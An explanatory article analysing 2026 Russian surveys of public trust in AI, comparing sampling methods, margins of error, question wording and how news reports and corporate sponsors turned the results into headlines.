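# Russian surveys of public trust in AI and willingness to use it

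## What the surveys measure and how samples are drawn

On 14 July 2026 the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported in *Исследование* (2026) that almost half of Russians were ready to turn to AI assistants, citing a survey by the media company Rambler&Co. The next day it reported in *Опрос показал, насколько россияне доверяют ИИ* (2026) that more than half of Russians trusted AI, citing a survey by the online retailer Ozon.

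The two figures measure different things, since a person can be ready to ask an assistant something without trusting it much. Neither company surveyed a cross-section of the country. Rambler ran its survey on its own websites, and Ozon's respondents were all between 18 and 55. Comparing either figure with one from another survey requires knowing what the question measured, who had a chance of answering it, what group the percentage is a share of, and whether the questionnaire used the term "AI" or "neural network".

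### Who runs the polls

WCIOM (also spelled VCIOM or VTsIOM), the Russian Public Opinion Research Center, is a state-owned pollster. Its daily telephone survey, Sputnik, reaches up to 1,600 people in at least 80 regions, according to VCIOM's *All Russian research Sputnik*. The Public Opinion Foundation (FOM) runs a regular national poll of about the same size. FOM's *Доминанты* (2026) reports 1,500 respondents in 97 localities for the round of 3–5 July 2026. The Levada Center is independent of the state, and its monitoring polls have had 1,600 respondents since 2009, according to its journal, *The Russian Public Opinion Herald* (2017).

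ISSEK, the statistics institute of the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a state university in Moscow, runs a much larger survey of digital life. ISSEK's *От фантастики к реальности* (2024) uses a round of that survey with 10,038 respondents aged 14 and over. Large internet companies such as Rambler and Ozon and banks such as VTB also publish surveys.

### Trusting, being willing, using, handing over

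Stated trust is how far people say they trust AI when a pollster asks without specifying a task or what is at stake. Ozon asked a question of this kind. Some pollsters are slightly more specific. The American pollster Quinnipiac (2026), for example, asks how much of the time people think they can trust the information AI generates.

Willingness to use is a person's statement that they would use AI for some purpose, whether or not they ever have. Rambler's "ready to turn to" is an example. Reported use is a person's own account of having used AI within a stated period, which may differ from what a meter or a service records. Delegation means letting AI make a decision, rather than asking it for information or advice. For example, an HSE survey of 2,007 adults in August 2021 asked whether a person or an AI system should make the final decision on civil matters such as taxes or public services,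 and 85% said a person.

The same person can score high on recent use of AI, willingness to use it again and general trust in it, but at the bottom on willingness to let it decide alone. For example, a woman whose knee has hurt for a week might describe the pain to a chatbot and read through the likely causes. If a pollster calls the next day, she will say that she has used AI in the past month and would do so again, and she will probably answer "rather yes" when asked whether she trusts it. But she will certainly say no if asked whether the chatbot should choose between physiotherapy and surgery with no doctor involved. Her answers are consistent because a bad list of causes wastes ten minutes and her doctor can correct it, whereas she may lose the use of her knee if the chatbot chooses the wrong treatment.

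In November 2024, WCIOM told respondents about AI in diagnosis and treatment advice. Interfax's *Over 40% of Russians feel positive about AI in healthcare* (2024) reports that 43% thought it could help improve patients' health. In WCIOM's poll of 3 July 2026, 82% wanted AI only as a helper that suggests options while a person decides. WCIOM asked different questions in different years, so the results don't show that the same people hold both views, but the 82% figure makes considerable overlap likely.

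Two news reports differ on what the 82% refers to. RIA Novosti's *Опрос показал, сколько россиян считают необходимым маркировать ИИ-контент* (2026) gives it as a view about AI in general, while Kozlova's *ВЦИОМ* (2026), a news item for the technology site iXBT, attaches it to matters of human life and health. Someone could easily insist on a human surgeon and let software pick the route home, so the two versions imply rather different public attitudes.

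People can also use AI without trusting it. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% of Americans had used AI and that 58% trusted it not much or not at all. These shares add up to 121%, so at least 21% of Americans must have used AI and distrusted it. Willingness to use AI can far exceed actual use. ISSEK found that in 2024 only 16% of Russian internet users had ever tried a generative AI tool, but 46% of the rest said they would like to.

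### Three ways of finding respondents

In a random sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, but even a careful sample misses some people. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) reports that the address list for its American panel covers about 97% of US households and leaves out, for example, people whose only address is a post-office box. Who is missed matters for any survey, and the three methods common in Russia miss quite different groups from those the American panel misses.

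**An own-audience survey** is one a company runs on its own sites or among its own customers. Rambler's survey covered just over 2,000 internet users between 3 and 13 July. It left out people who are offline, internet users who don't visit Rambler's sites, and visitors who ignored the questionnaire. Nobody knows how likely any given Russian was to be included. Respondents were 51% men and 49% women, but this nearly even split doesn't make them typical in other ways.

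An **online panel** is a pool of people who have signed up to answer internet surveys. Many panels take volunteers. WCIOM instead invites people it has reached by dialling random mobile numbers, as Smak, Yushkina and colleagues (2026) explain in *Opinion Monitoring*. This gives its panel a random starting point. Either way, the panel excludes people who don't use the internet or would never join.

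Few Russians are offline overall, but many older ones are. ISSEK's *Интернет стал нормой жизни россиян* (2026), which uses data from the state statistics agency, finds that 91% of people aged 15 and over went online in 2025, but only 65% of those aged 65 and over. In that older group, the share was 86% in Moscow and 38% in Oryol region. www1.ru's *More than 80% of Russians use the Internet daily* (2025) cites a figure from the audience-measurement company Mediascope, which put internet use among those aged 12 to 55 at 100%. Ozon's age range therefore covers people who are almost all online and excludes older Russians, many of whom an internet survey would miss.

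Among households without internet access, 76% told statisticians that they had no need for it, and only about a tenth cited the cost. People who see no use for the internet are unlikely to feel the same way about chatbots as internet users do, so leaving them out of a sample matters more than it would if they were offline by chance.

**A random telephone sample** reaches many of them. WCIOM draws landline and mobile numbers at random from the complete list of numbers in use in Russia and interviews 1,600 adults. *Новый проект Фонда ВЦИОМ* (pltf.ru, 2016), an account of a WCIOM Foundation project, identifies people with a poor signal and people who don't answer calls from strangers as groups the method misses. According to the same account, door-to-door interviewing, long the most common method in Russia, also misses people because interviewers fail to get into remote districts, guarded luxury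 housing and dangerous neighbourhoods.

Samples can also exclude people based on where they live. In February 2026, VTB surveyed 1,500 adults about AI, but only in places with more than 100,000 inhabitants, according to www1.ru's *A Quarter of Russians Fear Losing Their Jobs Due to AI* (2026). The sample therefore excluded residents of villages and small towns.

### What the margin of error covers

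Pollsters who use random samples usually publish a margin of error, the range within which chance alone would move a percentage. Suppose a share p of the population would answer yes, and the pollster asks n people at random. A single answer, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no, has variance p(1−p). The average of n independent answers has variance p(1−p)/n, and the square root of that is the standard error. About 95 samples in 100 land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, so the margin is

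1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

For a sample of 1,600 people and an answer chosen by half of them, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,600) = 0.0245, or about 2.5 percentage points either way. WCIOM states this as the maximum error for its poll of 3 July. Smak and colleagues give a range of 2.5–3.1% for WCIOM's surveys, and the same formula gives 3.1% for a sample of 1,000.

This margin of error is a maximum because p(1−p) is largest when p is one half. For an answer that only 6% choose, the margin at n = 1,600 is about 1.2 points. The margin is larger for subgroups and can reach nearly 7 points for 200 pensioners within the sample. The formula assumes a simple random sample, but WCIOM weights its answers to match the population, which usually makes the true margin somewhat wider.

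The margin of error describes how much results would vary if the pollster drew repeatedly from the same pool, so it does not account for people missing from that pool. Leaving them out causes an error equal to their share of the population multiplied by the difference between their answers and everyone else's. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of Russians online trust AI and 20% of those offline do. With 91% online, the true national share is 56.4%. A survey of internet users would find about 60%, which is 3.6 points too high, an error larger than the margin for a sample of 1,600. Questioning 160,000 people would cut the margin to a quarter of a point but would not reduce the 3.6-point error. Among people over 65, with 65% online and the same levels of trust, the error would be 14 points.

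A margin of error for Rambler's survey, 2.2 points for 2,000 respondents, would mean very little, because the survey leaves out a very large share of the population and nobody has measured how that share differs. Random samples are also subject to errors other than chance. Smak and colleagues warn that question wording and circumstances in the field can bias the results, and in Russia it is also uncertain whether people answer pollsters frankly.

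### A percentage of whom?

Headlines often leave out the base of a percentage, which is the group it is a share of. WCIOM's *Нейросети в нашей жизни*, published on 30 July 2026, reports that 78% of internet users had used neural networks in the past year. RIA Novosti's *Опрос показал, сколько россиян использовали нейросети за последний год* (2026) described the same result as "almost 80% of Russians". If 91% of people are online and the rest use no AI, 78% of internet users is about 71% of the population.

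WCIOM's next figure covers only people who had used neural networks, 58% of whom did so at least weekly. That is 45% of internet users, or roughly 41% of the population on the same assumption. The same survey can therefore produce figures of 78%, 71%, 58%, 45% and 41%.

ISSEK reports AI use and interest as shares of both the relevant internet users and everyone surveyed. In 2024, 16% of internet users had tried AI, or 13% of everyone surveyed. Among internet users who had not tried it, 46% wanted to, or 33% of everyone surveyed.

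News reports sometimes change both what a survey measured and the population it covered. WCIOM found that 64% of internet users expected AI to do them personally more good than harm over the next three to five years. The subheading of Karpenko (2026), *Большая часть населения России поддерживает развитие ИИ*, written for the state broadcaster's site Vesti, says that 64% of Russian citizens support the spread of AI. These are different measures, because a person may expect to benefit from a technology without wanting it to spread.

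### "AI" and "neural network"

Russians have two everyday names for AI. *Iskusstvenny intellekt* literally means "artificial intelligence", and *neiroset*, "neural network", is what people commonly call chatbots and image generators. According to ISSEK, users of the Russian search company Yandex looked up "neural network" 3.8 million times in September 2024 and "artificial intelligence" 798,000 times. Searches for "neural network" had grown eighteenfold since January 2022, while searches for "artificial intelligence" had grown threefold.

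Respondents probably think of different things when asked about "neural networks" and "AI". "Neural network" suggests a tool that someone opens and types into, while "AI" also covers software people hardly notice and machines that decide on loans or control weapons. Ozon's list of AI uses included product search and maps along with text and image generation. A respondent thinking of a map that gets her home every evening has good reason to say she trusts AI, but one thinking of an automated judge does not.

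WCIOM uses both "AI" and "neural networks" in its questions. It asked about "AI" for *Этика искусственного интеллекта* ("The ethics of artificial intelligence"), published on 27 July, and about "neural networks" in its survey of use three days later. News outlets also swap one term for the other when they report results. WCIOM found 67% in favour of using AI only in some areas of life, which *Никакой морали. Треть россиян не верят, что ИИ способен на этичные решения* (2026), in the government daily Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reported as a view about "the neural network". In April 2023 the Public Opinion Foundation asked about the rapid spread of neural networks, and 33% saw bad consequences for humanity. Interfax reported this under the headline *A third of Russians think rapid spread of AI endangers humanity* (2023).

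It is hard to tell from these polls how much the word alone affects answers, because the question and the sample also change. Asking the same question with one word to a random half of a sample and with the other word to the rest would show the effect. Quinnipiac instead defines the term first, telling respondents that AI is technology that lets computers do tasks people typically do, such as creating text and images or making decisions.

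## The Rambler and Ozon surveys of July 2026

Rambler asked internet users which everyday tasks they were ready to use "AI assistants" for, which decisions they didn't want to delegate, and how they preferred to deal with neural networks, according to *Исследование Rambler&Co* (2026), the company's release on the Russian technology news site CNews. The term "AI assistants" probably makes people think of a chatbot or a smart speaker.

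RIA Novosti published the answers on everyday tasks and general attitudes, but none on delegation. The omission is unfortunate because what people refuse to delegate would be better evidence of trust than their favourite uses. An Ozon survey from October suggests what those refusals might be. According to the state broadcaster RT, respondents preferred to deal with health, money and private life themselves.

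### What people would use an assistant for

RIA Novosti's report gives six groups of answers about everyday tasks, with a different verb for almost every one.

| Use | Share | Verb in RIA Novosti's report |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and simple explanations of difficult topics | 40% | "are ready to turn to" |
| A universal tool for all sorts of everyday situations | 18% | "perceive as" |
| Study, languages and new skills | 16% | "see benefit in" |
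| Planning the day, to-do lists and reminders | 14% | "need help with" |
| Shopping and household tasks | 6% | "noted" |
| Evening entertainment, leisure and travel | 6% | "noted" |

Rambler probably asked each person to pick only one use, because the shares add up to exactly 100%. If people could have picked several, the total would almost certainly have been higher. The report's wording also suggests this, since it follows the 40% with "another 16%" and "another 18%".

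Ozon's list of uses differs considerably. Of its respondents, 52% generated text, images or video with AI, 50% translated with it, 45% used it to search for products, a third came across it in maps and navigation, and a fifth in games and entertainment apps. These shares add up to about 200%, so respondents could evidently give several answers and gave about two on average.

Only 6% of Rambler's respondents chose shopping and household tasks, while 45% of Ozon's said they looked for products with AI. The difference in format probably explains much of this gap. Somebody who often asks a chatbot to compare washing machines would count under "advice" in Rambler's survey if she asks it for other advice more often. Ozon's respondents may also shop online more than most people, since Ozon is an online shop.

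Rambler's percentages could also total 100% if people were allowed to tick several answers and Rambler published each answer's share of all the ticks, as some companies do. The 40% would then be a share of ticks, not of people, and would not show how many people wanted advice. A single-choice question is the simpler explanation, and what follows assumes it.

Rambler's published results list six uses for an assistant but give no share for people who would not use one. On the other question, though, 11% said they had not yet found much real benefit in AI. If the same people answered both questions, Rambler must have counted those 11% under one of the six uses. Either the question had no answer for people who didn't want an assistant, or Rambler left those people out before it calculated the percentages.

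WCIOM's July poll on the ethics of AI did let respondents oppose any use of AI, and 9% did so, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported.

### How 40% became "almost half are ready"

The "almost half" in RIA Novosti's headline refers to the 40% who put advice and explanations first. The phrase overstates that figure somewhat, but the headline's other problems are more serious.

"Ready to turn to" is misleading, because the other 60% chose a different use for an assistant rather than saying they were unready to ask it for advice. The 18% who see AI as a universal tool would presumably take advice from it too, which brings the share to 58%. Most of the 16% who would use it for study and languages would surely also let it explain a difficult topic, which could raise the share to as much as 74%. The true share of respondents willing to ask AI for advice could therefore be anywhere from 40% to nearly 100%.

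So the headline probably understates willingness among respondents. It could overstate or understate willingness in the country as a whole, because the survey left some people out.

The word "ready" also comes largely from whoever wrote up the results. All six groups seem to have answered the same question, but the writer used "are ready" only for the advice group. If the writer had swapped the verbs, the same answers would have supported the headline "16% of Russians are ready to learn with AI" or "40% see benefit in AI's advice".

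Rambler wrote that 16% of respondents "see benefit" in AI for study, languages and new skills. RIA Novosti changed the verb again, writing in its opening sentence that 16% "use" AI for those things. A summary above the article, labelled as the work of RIA's own AI, repeats the claim. The article and summary both present willingness as reported use, but none of the published answers are about what people had actually done, so the 16% can't be taken as the share of Russians who study with AI.

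### From 19% to 89% positive

In the second set of answers, 44% of Rambler's respondents saw smart assistants as a good tool but not a solution to every problem. Another 26% hoped people would not gradually lose the ability to do things for themselves. 19% were positive and most valued the time and effort AI saves on routine work, while 11% had not yet found much benefit in it.

A person could hold several of these views at once, for example that AI saves time, that it can't solve everything, and that her children are forgetting how to write an essay. If respondents could pick only one answer, the 26% are those who put that worry first, and many more may share it.

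Rambler reported in its headline that 89% of Russians had positive experience of neural networks in everyday life. The published answers give 89% only by adding 44%, 26% and 19%, which counts everyone except the 11% who had found little benefit. That total includes the 26% whose chosen answer was a worry about people losing their independence. Rambler could also have defended 63%, by leaving out this worried group, or 19%, by counting only plainly positive answers.

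"Experience" also overstates the finding, because a person can consider AI a good tool without having used it. In November 2025, Rambler ran a joint poll with Sber, the state-controlled bank that makes the chatbot GigaChat. TASS's *One in four Russians use AI in daily life* reports that a quarter of those surveyed used AI in daily life, regularly or occasionally, and that another 13% were considering it. Use has grown since then, and the two samples may differ, but it is much more likely that Rambler relabelled opinions as experiences than that the share of people with good experiences rose from at most a quarter to 89% in eight months.

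The choice of answers also favoured a positive result. None of the four published answers lets people say that they distrust AI or think it harmful, and even the least favourable includes the word "yet", which suggests that the benefit will come with time. The survey therefore can't show how many people reject AI, but it does show that most respondents (the 44% and the 26%, or 70% in total) chose an answer with a reservation. Simple enthusiasm was less common than either of these answers.

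### What Ozon found about trust

Ozon asked about trust directly, so its answers are easier to interpret. Among 1,500 people aged 18 to 55, 49% said they tended to trust AI and 12% said they trusted it fully, according to RIA Novosti. Another 29% were neutral and 8% tended to distrust it, which leaves about 2% who distrusted it outright.

RIA Novosti added the first two figures and reported that "more than half" trust AI. Ozon's release, CNews' *Ozon: более 60% россиян доверяют искусственному интеллекту* (2026), put the share at more than 60%. Both figures are correct for the people who answered.

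Four fifths of those who trust AI said they "rather" trust it, and only 12% of the whole sample trust it fully. Ozon surveyed people again in October, and CNews' *Ozon: каждый третий россиянин пользуется ИИ ежедневно* (2026) reported that only 11% were ready to trust AI fully. A one-point change is well within what chance produces in samples of this size. Ozon had found practically the same thing twice, but its headline was about widespread trust in July and the rarity of full trust in October.

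Ozon also offered a neutral answer, which 29% chose. If they had been made to take a side, trust would have been between 61% and 90%, or about 75% if they had split evenly. Surveys without a neutral answer will therefore tend to find both more trust and more distrust than Ozon did, even among the same people.

It is less clear what the 61% trust AI to do. Ozon's list of uses may have made respondents think of harmless examples if they saw it before the question on trust, but the published accounts don't give the order of the questions.

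A week later, Ozon published more answers, which may well come from the same survey because the respondents were again 1,500 people aged 18 to 55. In CNews' *Ozon: 48% россиян считают, что ИИ делает онлайн-покупки безопаснее* (2026), 61% were neutral about the possibility that AI had written the answers they got from online services. 22% trusted information less when they learned that AI had prepared it. Only 17% trusted AI-written answers more than other people's recommendations or their own search results.

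So although six in ten respondents trust AI, more respondents seem to rate an answer lower for coming from AI than rate it higher. The two results are compatible, since a person can trust both a chatbot and her sister and still prefer her sister's advice. But the second question is closer to a choice people really face, and AI does worse on it. Ozon instead headlined the release with the finding that 48% think AI makes online shopping safer.

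Full trust was highest among people aged 18 to 24, and complete distrust was highest among those over 45, but RIA Novosti gives no percentages for either group. About 2% of the sample, or some 30 people out of 1,500, didn't trust AI at all. If a quarter of the respondents were over 45, and complete distrust were twice as common among them as in the whole sample, the finding about that age group would rest on 15 people. The survey is weak evidence that complete distrust is more common among people over 45, though this may well be true, and older people are more wary of AI in many surveys.

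Ozon's respondents also seem to use AI a great deal. Half of them said they generated content with it, while data from the mobile operator Beeline for the first quarter of 2026, reported in www1.ru's *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (2026), show one Russian in nine using AI. The gap is a reason to suspect that Ozon found unusually keen users, but it doesn't prove it, because an operator's records and people's memories measure different things.

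### The missing over-55s

Ozon seems to use this age limit routinely. Its August survey, which asked more than 1,000 people what they wanted from online marketplaces, also covered ages 18 to 55, CNews reported. The limit makes sense for a retailer that cares most about its most active customers, but the headline was about Russians in general.

How much the limit matters depends on two numbers. Let s be the share of Russian adults who are over 55, and t the percentage of them who trust AI. If Ozon's 61% is right for everyone from 18 to 55, then

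national trust = (1 − s) × 61% + s × t

People over 55 make up between 30% and 40% of Russian adults. Ozon's survey doesn't give a value for t, so the table uses several possible values.

| Trust among over-55s (t) | s = 30% | s = 35% | s = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 43% | 41% |
| 20% | 49% | 47% | 45% |
| 30% | 52% | 50% | 49% |
| 40% | 55% | 54% | 53% |
| 50% | 58% | 57% | 57% |
| 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |

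The values in the table span 20 points, almost entirely because of differences in t. Setting the formula equal to 50% and solving for t gives t = 61 − 11/s, with s as a fraction. "More than half of Russians trust AI" is therefore true if trust among the over-55s is above 24% for the lowest value of s, or above 34% for the highest, which is quite possible. Ozon's stronger claim, "more than 60% of Russians", is true only if at least 58% of older people trust AI, almost the same share as among the young and middle-aged. That is very hard to believe, given that a third of Russians over 65 don't go online and that Ozon itself found more wariness after 45.

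As a rough guess, half of older people who use the internet trust AI, and a fifth of those who don't. If 65% of older people are online, t is about 40% and national trust is about 54%. The online share for the whole group over 55 is somewhat higher than 65%, which would raise the result by about a point. On these assumptions, RIA's "more than half" would be correct, but only by a few points.

This assumes that Ozon's 61% holds for all Russians aged 18 to 55. If Ozon's sample was keener on AI than Russians of the same age, and the real figure was 55%, trust among the over-55s would have to exceed 41% instead of 30% for the national figure to pass one half (with s at 35%). A fairly small error in the figure for younger people would therefore make the headline much harder to defend.

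### Who answers, and who asks

One advantage of surveys like these is their speed. Rambler stopped collecting answers on 13 July, and RIA Novosti published the results at 2:21 the next morning. The samples can also be large, because a questionnaire on a busy website costs little per answer. Rambler's sample was bigger than the 1,600 of a typical WCIOM poll. A company can also ask about details that a national pollster would never have room for, such as whether people want help with to-do lists.

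These surveys also reach actual users, whose views are often what the company needs. On 4 August, Ozon began testing an AI assistant that helps shoppers choose products (Dexter, 2026, *Ozon запускает ИИ, который поможет выбрать покупку*). To decide whether to build such an assistant, Ozon has to know what its customers think, and the views of a pensioner who has never ordered anything online are irrelevant. The results become misleading when someone presents the views of a site's visitors as those of Russians in general.

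Visitors to a website also decide whether to answer, and those who find AI interesting are more likely to click on a questionnaire about it. If people who like AI are r times as likely to answer as everybody else, the ratio of people who like AI to everybody else is r times as high among respondents as among all visitors. For example, if 40% of visitors like AI and r is 2, the ratio rises from 40/60 to 80/60, and 57% of respondents will like AI.

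RIA Novosti doesn't say how Ozon found its respondents. If they selected themselves in this way, working backwards from the 61% puts the true share of people aged 18 to 55 who trust AI at 51% if r is 1.5, or 44% if r is 2. Putting the 51% into the formula for age, with s at 35% and t at 30%, gives national trust of 44%. Nobody has measured r for either survey, so the national figure of 44% is no better an estimate than 61%. But two ordinary biases, neither of them large, could be enough to turn a minority who trust AI into a reported majority.

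Two Ukrainian surveys from 2026 suggest how big such effects can be. In a nationwide poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, 37% had used AI at least once (dev.ua, *90% of Ukrainians know about AI, but only 37% have used it*, 2026). In a March survey that the research company Gradus ran through a smartphone app, 85% used AI regularly or occasionally (Gradus, *85% of Ukrainians use AI, but only 6% pay for it*, 2026). Most of the 48-point gap must come from who was in the sample, since people who answer surveys in an app tend to like apps. The difference in wording can't explain it, because the share who had used AI even once should have been the higher figure.

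Both sponsors, Ozon and Rambler, have something to gain from news that Russians are comfortable with AI. Ozon published its survey less than three weeks before it started testing its assistant. Andrei Dyadyunov, who leads Ozon's work on generative AI, commented on the July results for RIA Novosti, and in October he explained to Rossiyskaya Gazeta how AI lets sellers list a product on the marketplace in five to ten minutes. Rambler had polled people together with Sber in the run-up to AI Journey, an AI conference.

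Such an interest can affect a survey through the choice of questions, the answers offered and the figure used in the headline. Rambler's 89% is the clearest case, because the published answers show how much interpretation went into it. Nothing suggests that either company invented numbers.

The evidence on Ozon is more mixed. The company led with its most flattering total in July, but it also reported that 22% trust AI-written information less, and in October it put the low share of full trust in its headline. Dyadyunov said in July that people should treat AI's recommendations as help with a decision, not as unconditional truth. A company that sells AI has some reason to want careful customers, since those who expect too much will blame the company.

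RIA Novosti's two articles don't include the questionnaires, so outsiders can't settle most of these doubts. For Ozon, the most useful missing facts are how it recruited people and what share of each age group trusted AI. For Rambler, just knowing whether people could answer "none of these" would help a great deal.

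## Other company surveys of online users

Other companies' surveys from 2026 give very different pictures of how far Russians trust AI, but they asked different people about very different things. In August, the survey service Anketolog found that 92% of users trust AI's recommendations, according to Tretyak's Regions.ru report *Каждый второй следует советам ИИ* (2026). In October, fewer than 1% of people surveyed on a popular-science site thought it acceptable for AI to answer someone's personal messages with no human involved, according to Surikova's Lenta.ru report *Россияне оценили уровень доверия к ИИ* (2026).

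| Sponsor | Date in 2026 | Who answered | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTB† | February | 1,500 adults in towns of over 100,000 people | Jobs, thinking skills, household robots |
| Anketolog† | 28 August | Over 1,800 people, with results given for "users" | Trust in AI's recommendations |
| Ozon† | 2 October | Over 1,000 people aged 18 to 55 | Daily use and areas closed to AI |
| Pochta Mail and Novosti Mail† | 13 October | Unclear | Handing over routine tasks |
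| Pochta Mail and Hi-Tech Mail | 2 November | 1,765 readers of Hi-Tech Mail | Files and data people would give AI |
| Magram, Nauka Mail and HSE† | 3 November | Unclear | Use of AI and paying for what it makes |
| Odnoklassniki and Nauka Mail | 5 November | Over 2,700 people on Nauka Mail's site | AI in personal messages |

† Method of finding respondents unknown. Dates are those of publication, except for VTB's survey, which took place in February.

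The internet company VK owns the social network Odnoklassniki and all the Mail services, so it was involved in four of the seven surveys. Agreement among those four is weaker evidence than agreement between a VK survey and an Ozon survey.

### Anketolog's 92%

Tretyak gives the 92% as a share of "users" and says more than 1,800 Russians took part, but doesn't make clear whether all of them used AI. The report also omits the question's wording and the answer options. If Anketolog offered an answer such as "I partly trust them" and counted it as trust, its 92% would include many people like the 29% who were neutral in Ozon's July survey.

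People can also easily say they trust a recommendation without acting on it. A smaller group, 53%, said they regularly acted on AI's advice, so at least 39% of users trusted it without regularly following it. Only 31% had bought a product or service based on AI's advice, and about 8% had abandoned a large purchase after consulting it. Part of this drop arises because people can trust AI's advice about a product without needing to buy one. But the lower figures are a better guide to how much AI's advice influences people, because they describe what people say they have done.

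### How asking only users raises the figure

People who think chatbots give nonsensical answers mostly don't use them, and some of those who try them and get bad answers stop. A survey of users therefore leaves out many people who distrust AI. Using AI may also make people trust it more, but reported trust among users would be high even if using it had no effect on trust.

Let u be the share of the population who use AI. Suppose that 90% of users and 30% of non-users trust it. Then

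national trust = u × 90% + (1 − u) × 30%

If 90% of AI users and 30% of non-users trust AI, national trust is 60% when half the population uses AI and 72% when 70% do. A survey of users alone would find 90% in both cases, overstating national trust by 30 points in the first and 18 in the second. Leaving out people who are offline causes the same kind of error, but a smaller one, because there are far fewer of them.

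Both values of u are realistic for Russia, because the number of users depends on how "user" is defined. In Magram's survey, 50% of citizens were regular users, while WCIOM's July figure for use in the past year comes to roughly 71% of the population.

Asking only users may not fully explain why Anketolog found 92% trust and Ozon 61%. By the same formula, if users are 71% of the population and no non-users trust AI, overall trust would be 0.71 × 92%, or 65%, which is still above Ozon's figure. Something else, such as the wording or the answer options, must then have contributed. If "users" means only the half of the population who use AI regularly, 30% trust among everyone else would explain the whole gap. The first case is probably closer to the truth, since Ozon surveyed people under 56, who use AI more than the population as a whole.

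Surveys of users can also mislead about change over time. In the first example, half the population uses AI. If another 20% of the population starts using it because their employers require it, and these new users keep their old opinions, only 30% of them will trust AI. Trust among users will then fall from 90% to 73%, while national trust will stay at 60% because nobody has changed their mind. Someone who saw only the survey of users would wrongly conclude that people had lost trust in AI.

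### Health, money and private life

RT reported that 32% of respondents to Ozon's October survey used AI at least once a day, rising to 45% among those aged 18 to 25. RT wrote of "every third Russian", but the survey excluded people over 55. If few of them use AI every day, including them would probably bring the share closer to a quarter.

RT's summary is more sweeping than the percentages for health, money and private life. Respondents could choose several answers, and 35% would not trust AI with personal and life questions, 34% would not consult it about health, 33% about large purchases and finances, and 33% about relationships and family. So about two thirds did not rule out asking AI about their health, although some may not have thought about it.

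Only 11% were ready to use AI for everything, so the share who would keep it out of at least one of the four areas could be anywhere from 35%, if the same people ticked all four, to 89%. CNews reported the 11% as full trust, but if RT's wording is closer to the questionnaire, the similarity to July's 12% may be a coincidence.

Ozon also asked what kept people from using AI for personal purposes, and distrust of its answers came last among the published reasons:

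- 30% worried about the confidentiality of their data.
- 30% had no need of such help.
- 21% preferred to consult real people.
- 16% did not trust the quality of the answers.

Someone with a rash may well believe a chatbot would identify it correctly but not want to send a photo of it to an internet company. That refusal would show distrust of the company, or of whoever might steal its data, more than distrust of AI.

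Readers of the technology site Hi-Tech Mail were even more guarded about sharing data. According to *Россияне не рискуют доверять ИИ персональные данные и выражение чувств* (2026), from the regional news agency Tatar-inform, 71% would not give AI personal data, 61% would not give it financial data, and 32% would not give it health information. The health figure is close to Ozon's 34% for health questions. The financial figure is much higher than Ozon's 33% for money questions, probably because people can get advice about a mortgage without giving a card number.

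Among Anketolog's users, 59% trusted AI on mental health, 45% had looked to it for psychological support and 23% had uploaded private correspondence for it to analyse. The 59% is compatible with Ozon's result, because if a third of people refuse to discuss health with AI, up to two thirds may be willing. The two surveys seem opposed mainly because one reported the share who accept AI and the other reported the share who refuse it.

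In a personal crisis, 24% of Anketolog's respondents would rather turn to AI and 18% to friends or specialists. Even if the 18% applies to friends and specialists separately, at least 40% chose something else, perhaps a spouse or nobody. The finding therefore doesn't show that Russians generally prefer a chatbot's comfort to a person's.

### Help with a message, help with the housework

Odnoklassniki and Nauka Mail asked about AI in personal correspondence. In their survey, 47% wanted people to write their personal messages without any AI, 34% accepted AI for correcting mistakes or improving a text, and another 10% would accept a message written by AI if a person checked it first. Surikova reported the results as showing that Russians see AI above all as a helper under human control, but 44% accepted these supervised uses, so it would have been at least as fair to report that almost half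 of Russians want AI kept out of personal messages.

Respondents were more relaxed about greetings, and 36% said it didn't matter how someone made a greeting as long as they had paid attention to the recipient. They were stricter about pictures, with about 60% wanting a label, at least in some cases, on photographs that AI had created or substantially changed. These answers concern honesty between people as much as the reliability of AI, since someone who thinks chatbots write good birthday wishes may still be hurt to receive them from a relative.

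The survey by the research agency Magram, Nauka Mail and an institute at HSE had a similar result on disclosure. According to Kommersant's *Нейросети не прошли на платное* (2026), 71% considered it important to know whether AI had a part in making an intellectual product. Kommersant gives neither the sample size nor the dates of the survey. CNews reported from the same survey that 50% of citizens use AI regularly and that 65% of AI users work faster thanks to it. If "AI users" means the regular users, that 65% is about a third of citizens.

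In the same survey, 79% flatly refused to pay for courses or textbooks made by AI, and 78% refused to pay for creative works. Nikita Shulgin, the editor of Nauka Mail, took this as reluctance to entrust one's education to AI. Another possible reason is that people who can question a chatbot for free have little reason to buy a course that a chatbot wrote. People aged 18 to 25 were the most negative about AI-made courses, yet in Ozon's October survey they were the most likely to use AI daily, which makes it less likely that distrust is the main reason for refusing to pay.

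VTB asked about household robots without mentioning a price, and the answers were much more favourable. Almost 70% would have a humanoid robot with AI at home to clean and cook, www1.ru reported. Hardly anyone has lived with such a robot, and respondents could agree without spending money or considering what it might break. VTB published no figure for general trust in AI. A quarter of respondents feared their employer would replace them with AI within five to ten years, although only 7% had come across a case of someone losing a job to it. About half felt that AI had affected their memory, attention or thinking, with 32% saying the effect was good and 17% saying it was bad.

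The survey on routine tasks comes closest to measuring willingness to delegate. CNews' *Исследование Mail* (2026) reports that a third of Russians would entrust AI with routine tasks at work and in private life, but most were not ready to give up control of their affairs completely. The most popular tasks were finding files and data (22%), reminders about personal matters (15%) and sorting messages (11%). These add up to 48%, so the "third" in the headline must come from a narrower sum or a separate question. Email was the most common place to keep track of tasks (30%), which suggests that the respondents were largely users of Mail's own email service.

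### The results by task

The next table arranges the findings by task. A dagger again marks figures from surveys whose method of finding respondents is unknown.

| Task | Acceptance or use | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 22% would have AI find files and data (Pochta Mail and Novosti Mail†); 52% value it for understanding new topics faster (Ozon†) | No figure |
| Routine work | 35% let AI edit work documents (Hi-Tech Mail); 65% of AI users work faster with it (Magram†); almost 70% would accept a robot for housework (VTB†) | "Most" would not give up control completely (Pochta Mail and Novosti Mail†) |
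| Purchases | 31% of users have bought something on AI's advice (Anketolog†); 33% value its help in choosing (Ozon†) | 33% for large purchases and finances together (Ozon†) |
| Health | 59% of users trust AI on mental health (Anketolog†) | 34% would not ask about health (Ozon†); 32% would not share health data (Hi-Tech Mail) |
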